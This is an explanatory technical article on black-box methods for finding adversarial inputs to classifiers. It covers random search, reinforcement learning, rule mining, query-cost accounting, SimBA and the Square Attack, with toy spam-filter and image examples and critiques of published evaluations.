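# Reinforcement learning, random search and rule mining as ways to find inputs that fool a classifier

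## How a classifier can be fooled, and three ways to search for such inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a score for each class, such as "cat", "ship" or "truck". The class with the highest score becomes the label. A spam filter works the same way with two classes. Most classifiers learned their scoring from labelled examples, and they do well on inputs that resemble those examples but much worse on inputs that somebody has altered to fool them. Changes too faint for a person to notice can change a photograph's label from "cat" to "truck", and a few respelled words can get a spam message past a filter.

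An adversarial input, usually called an "adversarial example" in the literature, is an input changed within stated limits so that the classifier gets it wrong even though the right answer is still the same. The model under attack is called the target classifier. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces demonstrations of such attacks on spam filters to 2004 and the first effective methods against neural networks to 2013. Attackers look for adversarial inputs to get past a filter, and developers do so to learn how a model fails.

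Three kinds of search can find inputs that fool a classifier without examining its internals. Random search makes small random changes to an input and keeps the ones that help fool the classifier. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the changes. Rule mining searches many of the classifier's errors for a pattern that will cause more of them.

### Why the right answer has to stay the same

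At its broadest, an adversarial input is any input on which the classifier's label differs from the true one. If somebody redraws a handwritten 3 until it is a 5, a classifier is correct to answer "5", so the new image is not adversarial. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that this definition is hard to work with because someone has to supply the true label for every altered input. Researchers usually start from an input that the classifier gets right, permit only small changes, and assume that these leave the true label unchanged. The largest change they permit is called the perturbation budget, written ε.

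Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on the distance measure. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel, and the l2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a grey image of four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, shifting all four pixels by 8 gives an l-infinity distance of 8 and an l2 distance of √(4 × 64) = 16. Shifting only one pixel by 16 gives 16 on both measures. An l2 limit of 16 therefore allows both changes, while an l-infinity limit of 8 allows only the first.

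On CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual l-infinity budget is 8/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each photograph has 3,072 values, and all of them may change at once by up to that amount. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses this budget.

The distance is measured from the original input, however many rounds the search takes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a published attack that did not follow this rule. The attack, on a defence Fort had co-designed, kept each round within 8/255 of that round's starting image, but each round started from the previous round's output. After 20 rounds the change could reach 160/255, enough to obscure the picture with noise. The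 attack had reportedly cut the defence's accuracy to near zero. When Fort enforced the limit and used a stronger version of the defence, he measured a preliminary accuracy above 20%.

An altered input can stay within the budget and still have a different correct label. Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits to change what people saw. With an l-infinity budget of 0.3, which is common for such digits, their automated method changed the human label on 21% of images. With a budget of 0.4, it changed the label on 37%, and editing by hand changed it on 88%. One model was mathematically guaranteed to be 87% accurate under any change up to 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade images because it kept the original label after the correct one had changed. Since these images were designed to change the human label, the rates show what is possible within the budget rather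 than how often an ordinary attack changes the correct label.

Bartoldson and colleagues come closer to answering that second question. From a small human study of images that fooled their best model, they estimated that the original label no longer fit about 10% of attacked images. The model was trained to resist attacks, and images made to fool such models mislead people more readily than most attacked images do, so the estimate may be too high for ordinary classifiers.

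Text has no comparable measure of distance. Inserting "not" is a small edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a search that limits the number of edits must also check that they preserve the meaning.

With a budget or a distance in hand, a search can pursue either of two goals. Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, write them in roughly this form, where x is the input, y its true label, δ the change and L a loss that grows as the classifier does worse:

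- Largest error within a budget: choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Smallest change that causes an error: choose δ to minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the label of x + δ not being y.

Many searches track the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is positive when the classifier is correct and negative when it is wrong.

### Searching with gradients and without them

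Someone with full access to a neural network can use its gradient to search for inputs that fool it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one number per pixel value, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack of this type, moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original, and repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 with ε set to 8/255 when they make attacked images for training. One backward pass through the network gives the directions for all 3,072 pixel values at once, which makes this method far more efficient than trial and error.

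Searchers often can't use the model's gradient. The model may run on a company's servers, which accept inputs and return only answers. It may also have no useful gradient, as with a decision tree, whose score jumps from one value to another and is flat in between. Or the input may be discrete, like text, where a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. A searcher can train a substitute model and use its gradients to find inputs that fool it, but whether those inputs also fool the target depends on how closely the two models resemble each other.

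The alternative is to query the target classifier, which means sending it one input and receiving one answer. With score access, used in "score-based" attacks, the searcher sees the score or probability for each class. With label-only access, used in "decision-based" attacks, the searcher sees only the chosen class. Many real services return something between the two. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, gives the example of Clarifai, whose image models returned scores for at most 200 classes. A face-matching tool may answer only "match" or "no match".

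*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest attacks with access to the classifier's scores need dozens of queries, while attacks that see only its labels need thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) says that label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands. Both figures are background remarks in papers about defences, so they give an order of magnitude at best. NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

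A search that uses extra information badly can do worse than one that has less information. When Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to a setting that reveals only the top score, it mostly lost to an existing label-only attack, which uses no scores.

### Three searches on a toy spam filter

Suppose a filter adds up points: 2 for "free", 2 for "prize", 1 for "reward", 1 for "claim", 1 for an exclamation mark, and nothing for anything else. It labels a message as spam if the total is 4 or more. The message "Claim your free prize now!" scores 6. The searcher may make three edits, and a reader must still recognise the result as spam. Replacing "free prize" with "dental appointment" would get the message through, but the message would no longer be spam, so the filter would have made no error.

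Random search proposes one random edit at a time and keeps it only if the score falls.

| Query | Edit tried | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 6 | |
| 2 | "now" becomes "today" | 6 | no |
| 3 | "prize" becomes "reward" | 5 | yes |
| 4 | "!" becomes "." | 4 | yes |
| 5 | "free" becomes "fr3e" | 2 | yes, and the message passes |

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses this same rule on images and distinguishes it from blind sampling, which draws each complete set of changes afresh without using earlier answers. The table also shows why label-only access makes the search harder. Queries 2, 3 and 4 would all have returned "spam", so the search could not have told the two useful edits from the useless one. Label-only searches therefore often start with an input that the classifier already gets wrong and work back towards the original while the answer stays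 wrong.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent receives the current message and its score, picks an edit, and earns a reward equal to the fall in the score. By practicing on many messages, it learns a policy, which is a mapping from what it receives to the edits it tries. With a good policy for this filter, the agent first respells "free", which lowers the score from 6 to 4, and then swaps "prize" for "reward", which lowers it to 3. This takes three queries, compared with five for the random search.

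Those three are attack queries, used on a new input, but the queries used in training count too. If training took 2,000 queries, saving two per message offsets them only after 1,000 messages, provided the filter hasn't changed by then. Reinforcement learning can also work much like random search. One of the two agents that Domico and colleagues train keeps a proposed change only if it lowers the target classifier's confidence in the right class, which is the acceptance rule of random search, but training improves the changes it proposes.

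Rule mining starts from a collection of errors and looks for rules, which are patterns or replacements that cause errors on many inputs. A searcher who has collected several hundred spam messages that the filter missed might notice that many contain "fr3e" and write down the rule 'replace "free" with "fr3e"'. This rule takes 2 points off every message that contains "free" once, so any such message that scored 4 or 5 gets through. The message above is still caught because its score drops only to 4. Applying the rule requires no scores, and a developer can see from it that the filter's fault is matching exact spellings.

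Two measures help pick out candidate patterns. Support is the share of all inputs that contain the pattern, and confidence is the share of those inputs that get a given label. They can also point to a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data and that the classifier uses instead of the real reason for the label. If nearly all the legitimate mail in a spam filter's training data mentioned a meeting, spam that mentions a meeting may get through.

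### Counting the cost

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) lists three things to measure: how often the search succeeds, how many queries it needs, and how large the resulting changes are. The success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which the search found an adversarial version within its query limit. It means little unless that limit and the perturbation budget are reported with it. *Back in Black* (2021) shows that papers have used different combinations of limit and budget, so their success rates often can't be compared.

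Many papers, including *Adversarial Agents*, report the average number of queries for successful attacks only. This leaves out the queries used in failed attempts, so a method that often fails can appear to need fewer queries than it does.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 50 | 90 |
| Average queries on successes | 100 | 300 |
| Total spent on successes | 5,000 | 27,000 |
| Total spent on failures | 50,000 | 10,000 |
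| Queries per success, failures included | 1,100 | about 411 |

The usual average counts only successes, and by that measure A needs a third as much effort as B. When the effort spent on failures is included, A needs more than twice as much effort per success as B. A's usual average is low partly because it excludes the hard inputs that A fails on. B solves those inputs slowly, which raises its average.

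The same bias occurs in published numbers. In one comparison on ImageNet photographs with a cap of 10,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues report an average of 1,100 queries for their own random search and 651 for a rival called SimBA-DCT. But the rival failed on 35.5% of the images, while their method failed on 7.1%. If every failure ran to the cap, their method used roughly 1,860 queries per success and the rival roughly 6,150. They noticed the bias and recomputed the averages on images where all the compared attacks had succeeded. On those images, their method needed 352 queries and the rival needed 647. This comparison is fair to both methods, but it doesn't measure how they perform on the hard images.

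The number of evaluations per success is an old measure in numerical optimisation. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) define it in *COCO*, a platform for comparing optimisers, as the total number of evaluations across all runs divided by the number of successful runs. With success rate p, this equals the average number of evaluations in a successful run plus (1 − p)/p times the average number in a failed run.

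The second term makes the measure depend on when the search stops. If all of A's successes arrive within 200 queries, lowering its cap to 200 reduces its queries per success from 1,100 to 300, which is fewer than B's. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) describes an alternative measure that avoids this by assuming that a failed search uses as many queries as a successful one. By that measure, A needs 200 queries per success and B needs 333, whatever the cap.

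Both rankings are valid, but for attackers with different goals. An attacker who needs any fifty messages to get through, and can give up early on the difficult ones, does better with A and a low cap. An attacker who needs a particular message delivered is better off with B, despite the extra effort.

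## What theory says about the number of queries

Blind sampling is the easiest search to analyse, because no draw depends on an earlier answer. Suppose a share p of the allowed changes fools the target classifier. Each attempt uses one query, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves the searcher back at the start. The average number of queries E therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, so E = 1/p. If one change in a thousand works, blind sampling takes 1,000 queries on average, but 37% of such searches would still have found nothing after 1,000 queries, and 5% after 3,000.

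The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on p when the search fails. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 independent random changes without a success, a searcher can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.03%. This limits how common the errors are but doesn't rule them out. If one change in 10,000 worked, a run of 10,000 failures would still happen 37% of the time.

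The limit also applies only to the distribution that the searcher sampled. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 25 agents to cross a grid without hitting obstacles and tested each for about 120,000 actions. None of them collided, so by the 3/n rule collisions should be rarer than 1 in 40,000 actions. A formal verifier, which checks whole regions of inputs mathematically, then found that between 0.05% and 0.09% of the input domain made the agents steer into an obstacle. With 120,000 independent uniform draws from that domain, the tests would have hit about 60 to 108 unsafe inputs, so the test runs evidently seldom reached those inputs. These agents choose movements instead of class labels, but anyone who tests an image classifier with one kind of noise and draws conclusions about every change within the budget risks the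 same mistake.

### Why random changes rarely work on images

A linear classifier shows why p can be so small. It computes a weighted sum of the pixel values and picks one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. Let r be the l2 distance from an image to the boundary where the sum is zero. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to it and has length r.

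A random change of length t is mostly perpendicular to the line to the boundary. With d pixel values, a direction of length 1 has d components whose squares add up to 1, so a typical component is about 1/√d. The part of the random change along the line is therefore about t/√d, and half the time it points away from the boundary. For this part to cover the distance r to the boundary, t has to be about r√d. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so random noise has to be about 55 times as large as the smallest change that reaches the boundary.

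The cost of blind sampling rises very steeply when the noise is smaller than that. The part that points towards the boundary follows almost a normal distribution with standard deviation t/√d, so p ≈ Φ(−r√d/t), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With 3,072 pixel values, this gives:

| Length of the random change, in multiples of the best change | Average queries for blind sampling |
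|---|---|
| 55 | 6 |
| 20 | 360 |
| 15 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 70 million |

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the √d gap for linear classifiers and then study a partly random search. They draw m random directions and look for the smallest combination of them that fools the classifier. This change is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest change overall. If m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10, so a search that does well within relatively few random directions removes most of the √d gap when d is large.

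They checked this on four image networks, averaging over 1,000 images for each. For m between a hundredth and a quarter of d, the change needed to fool the networks was on average 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) later derived bounds for other kinds of noise and found that these also predicted the behaviour of deep networks accurately.

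The boundary of a real network is curved, and the 2016 proof holds only if the curve is very gentle. For a single random direction and 3,072 pixel values, a ball with a radius of at least 15,000 times r has to fit against the boundary on either side. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure curvature in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices, which looked nearly flat except where the regions of several classes met. Their averages go down only to m = d/100, so they support the √(d/m) rule better than they support the factor of 55 for a single direction.

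A more practical limitation is that an attacker doesn't have to sample directions uniformly. Andriushchenko and colleagues start their attack with random vertical stripes, which image networks are unusually sensitive to. These stripes alone fooled one ImageNet network on at least half of the images at the first query. The table above would be a poor guide to that search, because p depends on how directions are sampled as much as on the classifier.

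Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a classifier's error rate under noise to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial input. For a linear classifier, if normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ per pixel causes errors at rate μ, the nearest error lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 away from the original, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer. About 100 noisy queries would be enough to find an error and infer that much closer ones exist, but not to locate them.

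To test this on networks, they measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate on each image and used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell close to the linear prediction. They also used a theorem showing that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the classifier's errors. Because the theorem covers only the noisy copies, it doesn't prove that the clean image is close to an error.

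One of their models, a handwritten-digit classifier whose training included adversarial inputs, doesn't fit the pattern. It resists small l-infinity changes, but under normally distributed noise it classified only 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained model. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from linear, since the model seems to have learned to round pixel values to black or white. With such a boundary, a model can make many errors under noise even when there are none very close to the original image.

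Error rates under noise also vary a lot between images. For one model trained on noise, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000. Because of this variation, the 1/p formula has to be applied to each image separately. If p is 10% on half of the images and 0.1% on the other half, the average p is about 5%, which suggests 20 queries per image. The true average is (10 + 1,000)/2 = 505 queries, nearly all of them for the images with the lower p.

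### What keeping the helpful steps saves

Random search avoids most of these queries by using the scores. Suppose all 3,072 weights of the linear classifier have the same size but differ in sign, and the searcher may move each pixel value up or down by ε. Call the change in score from one such move one unit. Moving every value the right way lowers the score by 3,072 units, while moving them in random directions typically shifts it by √3072, or about 55, units because the changes mostly cancel. This is the same gap as before.

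Random search starts by changing each pixel in a random direction. It then reverses one pixel's direction per query and keeps the reversal if the score falls, so each query permanently settles the direction of one pixel. After k pixels, the score is on average k units below that of the original image, because the effects of the remaining pixels still cancel out. If the classifier errs once the score has dropped by 300 units, random search needs about 300 queries, whereas blind sampling would need about 30 million.

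The saving is this large because the pixels of a linear classifier don't interact. In a network, the best direction for one pixel depends on what the others are doing, so a choice that helped early on can do harm later, and the search can reach a point where no small step improves anything. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a correspondingly weaker result for random search on a non-linear score. It rests on these assumptions:

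- The score is smooth, meaning that its gradient never changes abruptly.
- There is no perturbation budget and no limit on pixel values.
- The random updates average out to zero, and their average squared length is bounded.
- The updates overlap on average by some minimum amount with every possible direction.

Under these assumptions, the bound on the smallest gradient the search can expect to meet in T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many queries halve the bound. The search therefore approaches a critical point, where very small steps barely change the score. The classifier may still classify the input correctly at that point, so the search isn't guaranteed to find an adversarial input.

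Real attacks break several of the conditions. Most attacks work within a budget, and an altered image must keep its pixel values within the valid range. Many networks use units that cut off negative values at zero, which makes the score non-smooth. The Square Attack's l-infinity updates fail the overlap condition because they shift a whole square in the same direction within each colour. A chequerboard pattern inside a square with an even number of pixels per side cancels out exactly, so the search can't detect it. A variant that picks each pixel's direction independently meets the condition, but on an ImageNet network it averaged 153 queries, compared with 73 for the actual attack. The proof doesn't cover the actual attack, which apparently does better because real networks react more to uniform patches than to chequerboards.

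### When training first pays off

Reinforcement learning uses queries for training before the first attack. Suppose training takes Q queries, after which the agent needs a queries per success and random search needs b. To fool the classifier on N inputs, the agent needs Q + aN queries in total and random search needs bN. If a is less than b, the agent needs fewer queries in total once N exceeds Q/(b − a), the training queries divided by the queries saved per input. For example, if training takes 1,000,000 queries and the agent saves 50 per input, the two totals are equal at 20,000 inputs.

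If random search needs 200 queries per success, an agent can save at most 200 queries per success, so even a perfect agent would need at least 5,000 inputs to make up for a million training queries. The comparison is fair only if a and b include the queries used in failed attempts and both methods succeed equally often. If the owner retrains the target classifier after 10,000 inputs and the policy stops working, the agent in the first example never saves as many queries as its training used.

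The more the weaknesses of different inputs have in common, the more queries an agent can save. With the linear classifier, all inputs share the same weaknesses. An attacker can learn all the weights with 3,073 queries, one for the original score and one for each pixel. It then knows the best change for every input and needs only one query for each. By the 11th input, it has used fewer queries in total than a random search that takes 300 per input. In a network, the gradient differs from one image to the next, so less of what the agent learns on one image helps with another.

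There are also proofs that some classifiers force an attacker to make many queries. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) consider an attacker who must make all queries before choosing a change for each input. The attacker sees only the labels the classifier returns, but has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the right answers and the learning algorithm. Only the training examples are secret. The attack succeeds if it causes at least half of the errors that someone with full knowledge of the classifier could cause.

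Their lower bound comes from counting. With two classes, q queries can return at most 2^q different sequences of answers, so the attacker can have at most 2^q different plans. Suppose each plan works against at most one in a million of the classifiers that training might have produced. To succeed 99% of the time, the attacker needs at least 990,000 plans, and so at least 20 queries. The more the boundary depends on chance details of the training sample, the fewer classifiers each plan works against and the more queries the attacker needs.

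Głuch and Urbanke apply this to two artificial tasks. The first uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, so its boundary in one place reveals little about its boundary elsewhere. When the data are points from two parallel line segments, the attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. The second task uses a simple type of network on data that lie on spheres, and there the number of queries is at least proportional to the dimension. Neither result limits a search that can keep querying about the input it wants to change. The results are more relevant to rule mining and to policies that must work with few attack queries. Nobody has used this method to derive a comparable figure for a large image network.

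### How many examples a rule needs

A rule such as 'replace "free" with "fr3e"' needs testing before anyone relies on it. The test should estimate the share of matching inputs on which the rule causes an error, and ten successes out of ten are weak evidence that this share is high. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, a rule that fails to cause an error on a quarter of matching inputs could still produce that result.

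Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of examples needed for any desired precision. With n independent examples, the chance that the measured share misses the true one by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). By this bound, the searcher needs 738 matching examples to get within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the pattern has a support of 1%, that means collecting about 73,800 inputs. Checking the examples may take more work than querying the classifier, since somebody has to confirm that the right answer is still the same after the replacement.

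Rule mining tests so many patterns that some will seem to predict errors purely by chance. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 20% of inputs and that a miner tests 10,000 patterns, each of which occurs in five inputs and has nothing to do with the errors. The chance that all five inputs are errors is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, so about three of the 10,000 patterns will occur only in errors. About 500 would pass a conventional 5% significance test. The number of candidates also grows quickly with the length of the pattern. For example, a vocabulary of 5,000 words contains about 12.5 million pairs.

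One remedy is to test every rule on more matching examples. To have 95% confidence that the measured shares for all K candidates are within t of their true values, each rule needs ln(2K/0.05)/(2t²) matching examples. With 10,000 candidates and t set to 5 percentage points, each rule needs 2,580, about 3.5 times as many as if only one rule were tested. The increase is modest because the requirement grows with the logarithm of K, but rare patterns seldom have that many matches.

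Mining rules on one set of inputs and testing the survivors on another takes fewer queries. If 20 rules survive, only those 20 count as candidates in the second test, and each needs 1,337 fresh examples. All of these numbers hold only if the examples are independent. A thousand spam messages from one campaign may amount to little more than one example, and a rule that passed on last year's mail can fail on this year's.

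### Why a search is a poor way to measure error rates

A search might also be used to estimate how common errors are. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, study when that works. They mainly study fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly mutates inputs to expose software bugs, but they also test image classifiers. They model a search as a walk in which each input depends on the one before. According to their theorem, after T steps the share of errors that the walk has met differs from the true share by at most √(ln T/T) + √(4δ/T), with a probability of at least 1 − 1/T². Here δ, the relaxation time, is roughly the number of steps before the starting point stops influencing the walk, and it equals 1 for independent draws.

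In their CIFAR-10 experiment, they ran four kinds of walk on 600 images for each of four networks, with an l-infinity budget of 16/255 and ten runs of 5,000 steps. Three of the walks took small, medium or large random steps, and the fourth drew a new uniform change at each step. To get a reference error rate, they drew another 2,000 uniform changes per image. The results below are for one network, whose reference rate was 0.159, and include the limit that the theorem implies for 5,000 steps.

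| Walk | Relaxation time δ | Measured gap (± standard error) | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | 45.5 | 0.142 ± 0.108 | 0.232 |
| Medium steps | 10.0 | 0.102 ± 0.104 | 0.131 |
| Large steps | 3.1 | 0.178 ± 0.109 | 0.091 |
| Fresh uniform draws | 1.0 | 0.070 ± 0.101 | 0.070 |

Fresh draws came closest on all four networks, which Xu and colleagues take as confirmation of their theory, but the evidence is thin. The differences between the walks are about as large as the standard errors. The large steps did worst on every network although they had the second-shortest relaxation time, and here their gap was about twice the limit. The design also favored fresh draws, because the reference rate came from the same kind of draw. Xu and colleagues describe including fresh draws as a calibration choice and do not claim that uniform sampling is the best way to find errors.

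The proof is also weak because it applies Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent observations, to successive steps of a walk, which depend on each other. Only separate runs are independent, and the stated probability would require about as many runs as there are steps in each run. The experiment had ten runs of 5,000 steps each. Even without this problem, the theorem couldn't show which of two searches gives the better estimate, because a smaller limit doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

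None of the walks in the CIFAR-10 experiment used the classifier's scores, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of random search that attackers use. A guided search, which keeps whatever lowers the score of the right class, samples disproportionately near errors, and running it for longer doesn't correct this bias. Xu and colleagues address this by assuming that errors are extremely rare and that the search oversamples them by no more than some fixed factor. The observed and true shares of errors are then both close to zero, and so is the difference between them, even if one is many times the other.

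For the linear classifier, random search found an error after about 300 queries, even though only one random change in 30 million causes an error. Reading the search's record as an error rate would give 1 in 300, which is too high by a factor of 100,000. Independent uniform draws would give an unbiased estimate, but they would take about 30 million queries on average to produce the first error.

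## Random search on image classifiers

A random search on images has a starting change, a proposal distribution and a rule for deciding which changes to keep. The proposal distribution determines which changes the search can try next and how likely each one is. All attacks of this kind use much the same rule, so they differ mainly in their proposal distributions, and a better distribution can reduce the number of queries several-fold.

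### SimBA: one direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues describe SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. It needs score access, a list of directions and a step size s. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. The search repeats these steps:

1. Pick at random a direction that it has not tried yet.
2. Add s in that direction and query the classifier. If the probability of the true class falls, keep the change.
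3. Otherwise subtract s instead and query again, and keep that change if the probability falls.
4. If neither change helps, drop the direction for good.

The search stops as soon as another class has the highest probability. Adding s often works on the first try, so an update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

SimBA's choice of directions keeps the total change small, even though it doesn't enforce a perturbation budget. The directions are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, so the squared lengths of the steps add up, and after T steps of size s the l2 length of the change is at most s√T. For example, a hundred steps of 0.2 produce a change no longer than 2. Reusing a direction could break this bound, because two steps along the same line can add up to 2s. Halving the step size allows four times as many steps within the same bound.

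For large photographs, wave patterns are better search directions than single pixels. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes an image as a sum of these patterns, from broad to fine, and SimBA-DCT starts with only the broadest eighth of them. Guo and colleagues tested random directions of both kinds on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with ImageNet photographs. Adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true class's probability for 98% of the wave patterns and 73% of the single pixels. Over 1,000 images, the median number of queries was 582 with wave patterns and 944 with pixels.

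The broad patterns also exclude some solutions. In targeted attacks, which must make the classifier output a class chosen in advance, SimBA-DCT still failed on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, wave patterns did not reduce the number of queries. Targeted attacks there averaged 353 queries with wave patterns and 322 with pixels.

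*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) reports an attempt to build a better list of directions from the gradients of substitute networks. These directions easily beat single pixels but only about matched the DCT wave patterns. The paper concludes that a well-tuned DCT list is probably as good as any single fixed list for this kind of search.

SimBA also can't undo a bad step, because every later direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SimBA's success rate stops rising once the change to the image reaches the budget. With steps of 0.2 and an l2 budget of 5, that happens after 625 steps.

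### The Square Attack

The Square Attack uses nearly the whole perturbation budget from the first query and can overwrite its earlier choices. In the l-infinity version, it keeps almost every pixel value ε above or below the original, because successful attacks usually end up at those limits. The exceptions are values that this change would push outside the valid brightness range. The search therefore only has to choose whether to raise or lower each value.

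It starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe, it chooses up or down at random in each of the three colour channels (red, green and blue). Each later query tests one square:

- **Size:** A schedule sets the share p of the image that the square covers. The side of the square is √p times the width of the image, rounded to a whole number of pixels.
- **Place:** Every position where the square fits inside the image is equally likely.
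- **Colour:** For each channel, the search picks up or down at random and sets every value of that channel inside the square accordingly. This gives eight possible colours.

The search keeps the square if the margin is lower than the best so far. Otherwise it restores the previous image. It stops when the margin becomes negative or the queries run out.

For ImageNet, p starts at 5%. With a limit of 10,000 queries, it halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 35, 25, 18, 13, 9, 6, 4 and 3. The large squares set the coarse pattern, which the small ones then refine. If the query limit is lower, the halvings happen proportionally earlier.

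The l2 version has a single budget for the changes to all pixels. It picks two square windows, removes the change from one and uses the freed budget for a stronger change in the other.

This short example run uses a photograph of a cat and invented scores. The margin starts at 0.70, and "dog" is the strongest wrong class throughout.

| Query | Change tried | Cat | Dog | Margin | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
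| 1 | stripes | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 | starting point |
| 2 | square at top left, red up, green and blue down | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 | no |
| 3 | square in the centre, all channels up | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.07 | yes |
| 4 | square overlapping the last one, all channels down | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.02 | yes, and the label is now "dog" |

The fourth query undoes part of the third query's change, which SimBA could not do. SimBA would also have rejected this square because the score for "cat" rose from 0.44 to 0.45. The Square Attack accepts it because the score for "dog" rose more.

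In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) measured how much tracking the strongest wrong class matters. They argue that an attack which only lowers the true class's score wastes queries by drifting between wrong classes. Their method picks whichever wrong class leads early in the search and targets it from then on. In 4,500 runs on five ImageNet classifiers, it raised the success rate of two random searches, SimBA and a version of the Square Attack without the margin, by up to 27 percentage points. Attacks that already used the margin gained nothing, which suggests that the margin has the same effect.

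The margin works less well in targeted attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that the strongest competitor to the target class keeps changing, so successive updates cancel out. For these attacks they use a loss that includes every class's score. Even so, making the Inception v3 network predict a chosen class took 4,584 queries on average, compared with 197 for causing any error.

### Why squares and stripes work

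A convolutional network first slides small filters over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values in a small window by its weights and adds up the results. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can affect a filter's output most with a change that covers the whole window.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the most complete filter windows. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 3 × 12 strip contains 10. If the pixels are scattered, they may not cover any. The proof only concerns how much the first layer's output could change, so it doesn't guarantee that a square is more likely to change the final label.

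A second argument explains why the square has a uniform colour. Raising the values of neighbouring pixels often changes the score in the same direction. If all 2,500 pixels in a 50-by-50 square have the same effect, raising them all by the same amount changes the score 2,500 times as much as raising one, compared with about 50 times as much if each is raised or lowered at random.

The evidence for the stripes comes from experiments in which Andriushchenko and colleagues tested each design choice on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50 and a budget of 0.05. All the versions below used the same acceptance rule.

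| Shape of update | Up or down chosen | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | for each value | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | for each channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | for each value | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | for each channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | for each channel | random values | 91 | 26 |
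| Square | for each channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | for each channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Every version fooled the network on every image, so failed attempts don't distort these averages. Changing only the proposals cut the average from 401 queries to 73. Most of the reduction came from grouping the changed pixels together, and using squares instead of rectangles removed another 20 queries.

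The attack also worked on three networks with dilated filters, averaging between 48 and 86 queries. These filters skip pixels, so the window argument doesn't fully apply to them. The starting size of the squares made little difference. The average on ResNet-50 stayed below 140 queries for every starting size p from 1.25% to 40%.

### What the Square Attack achieved in 2020

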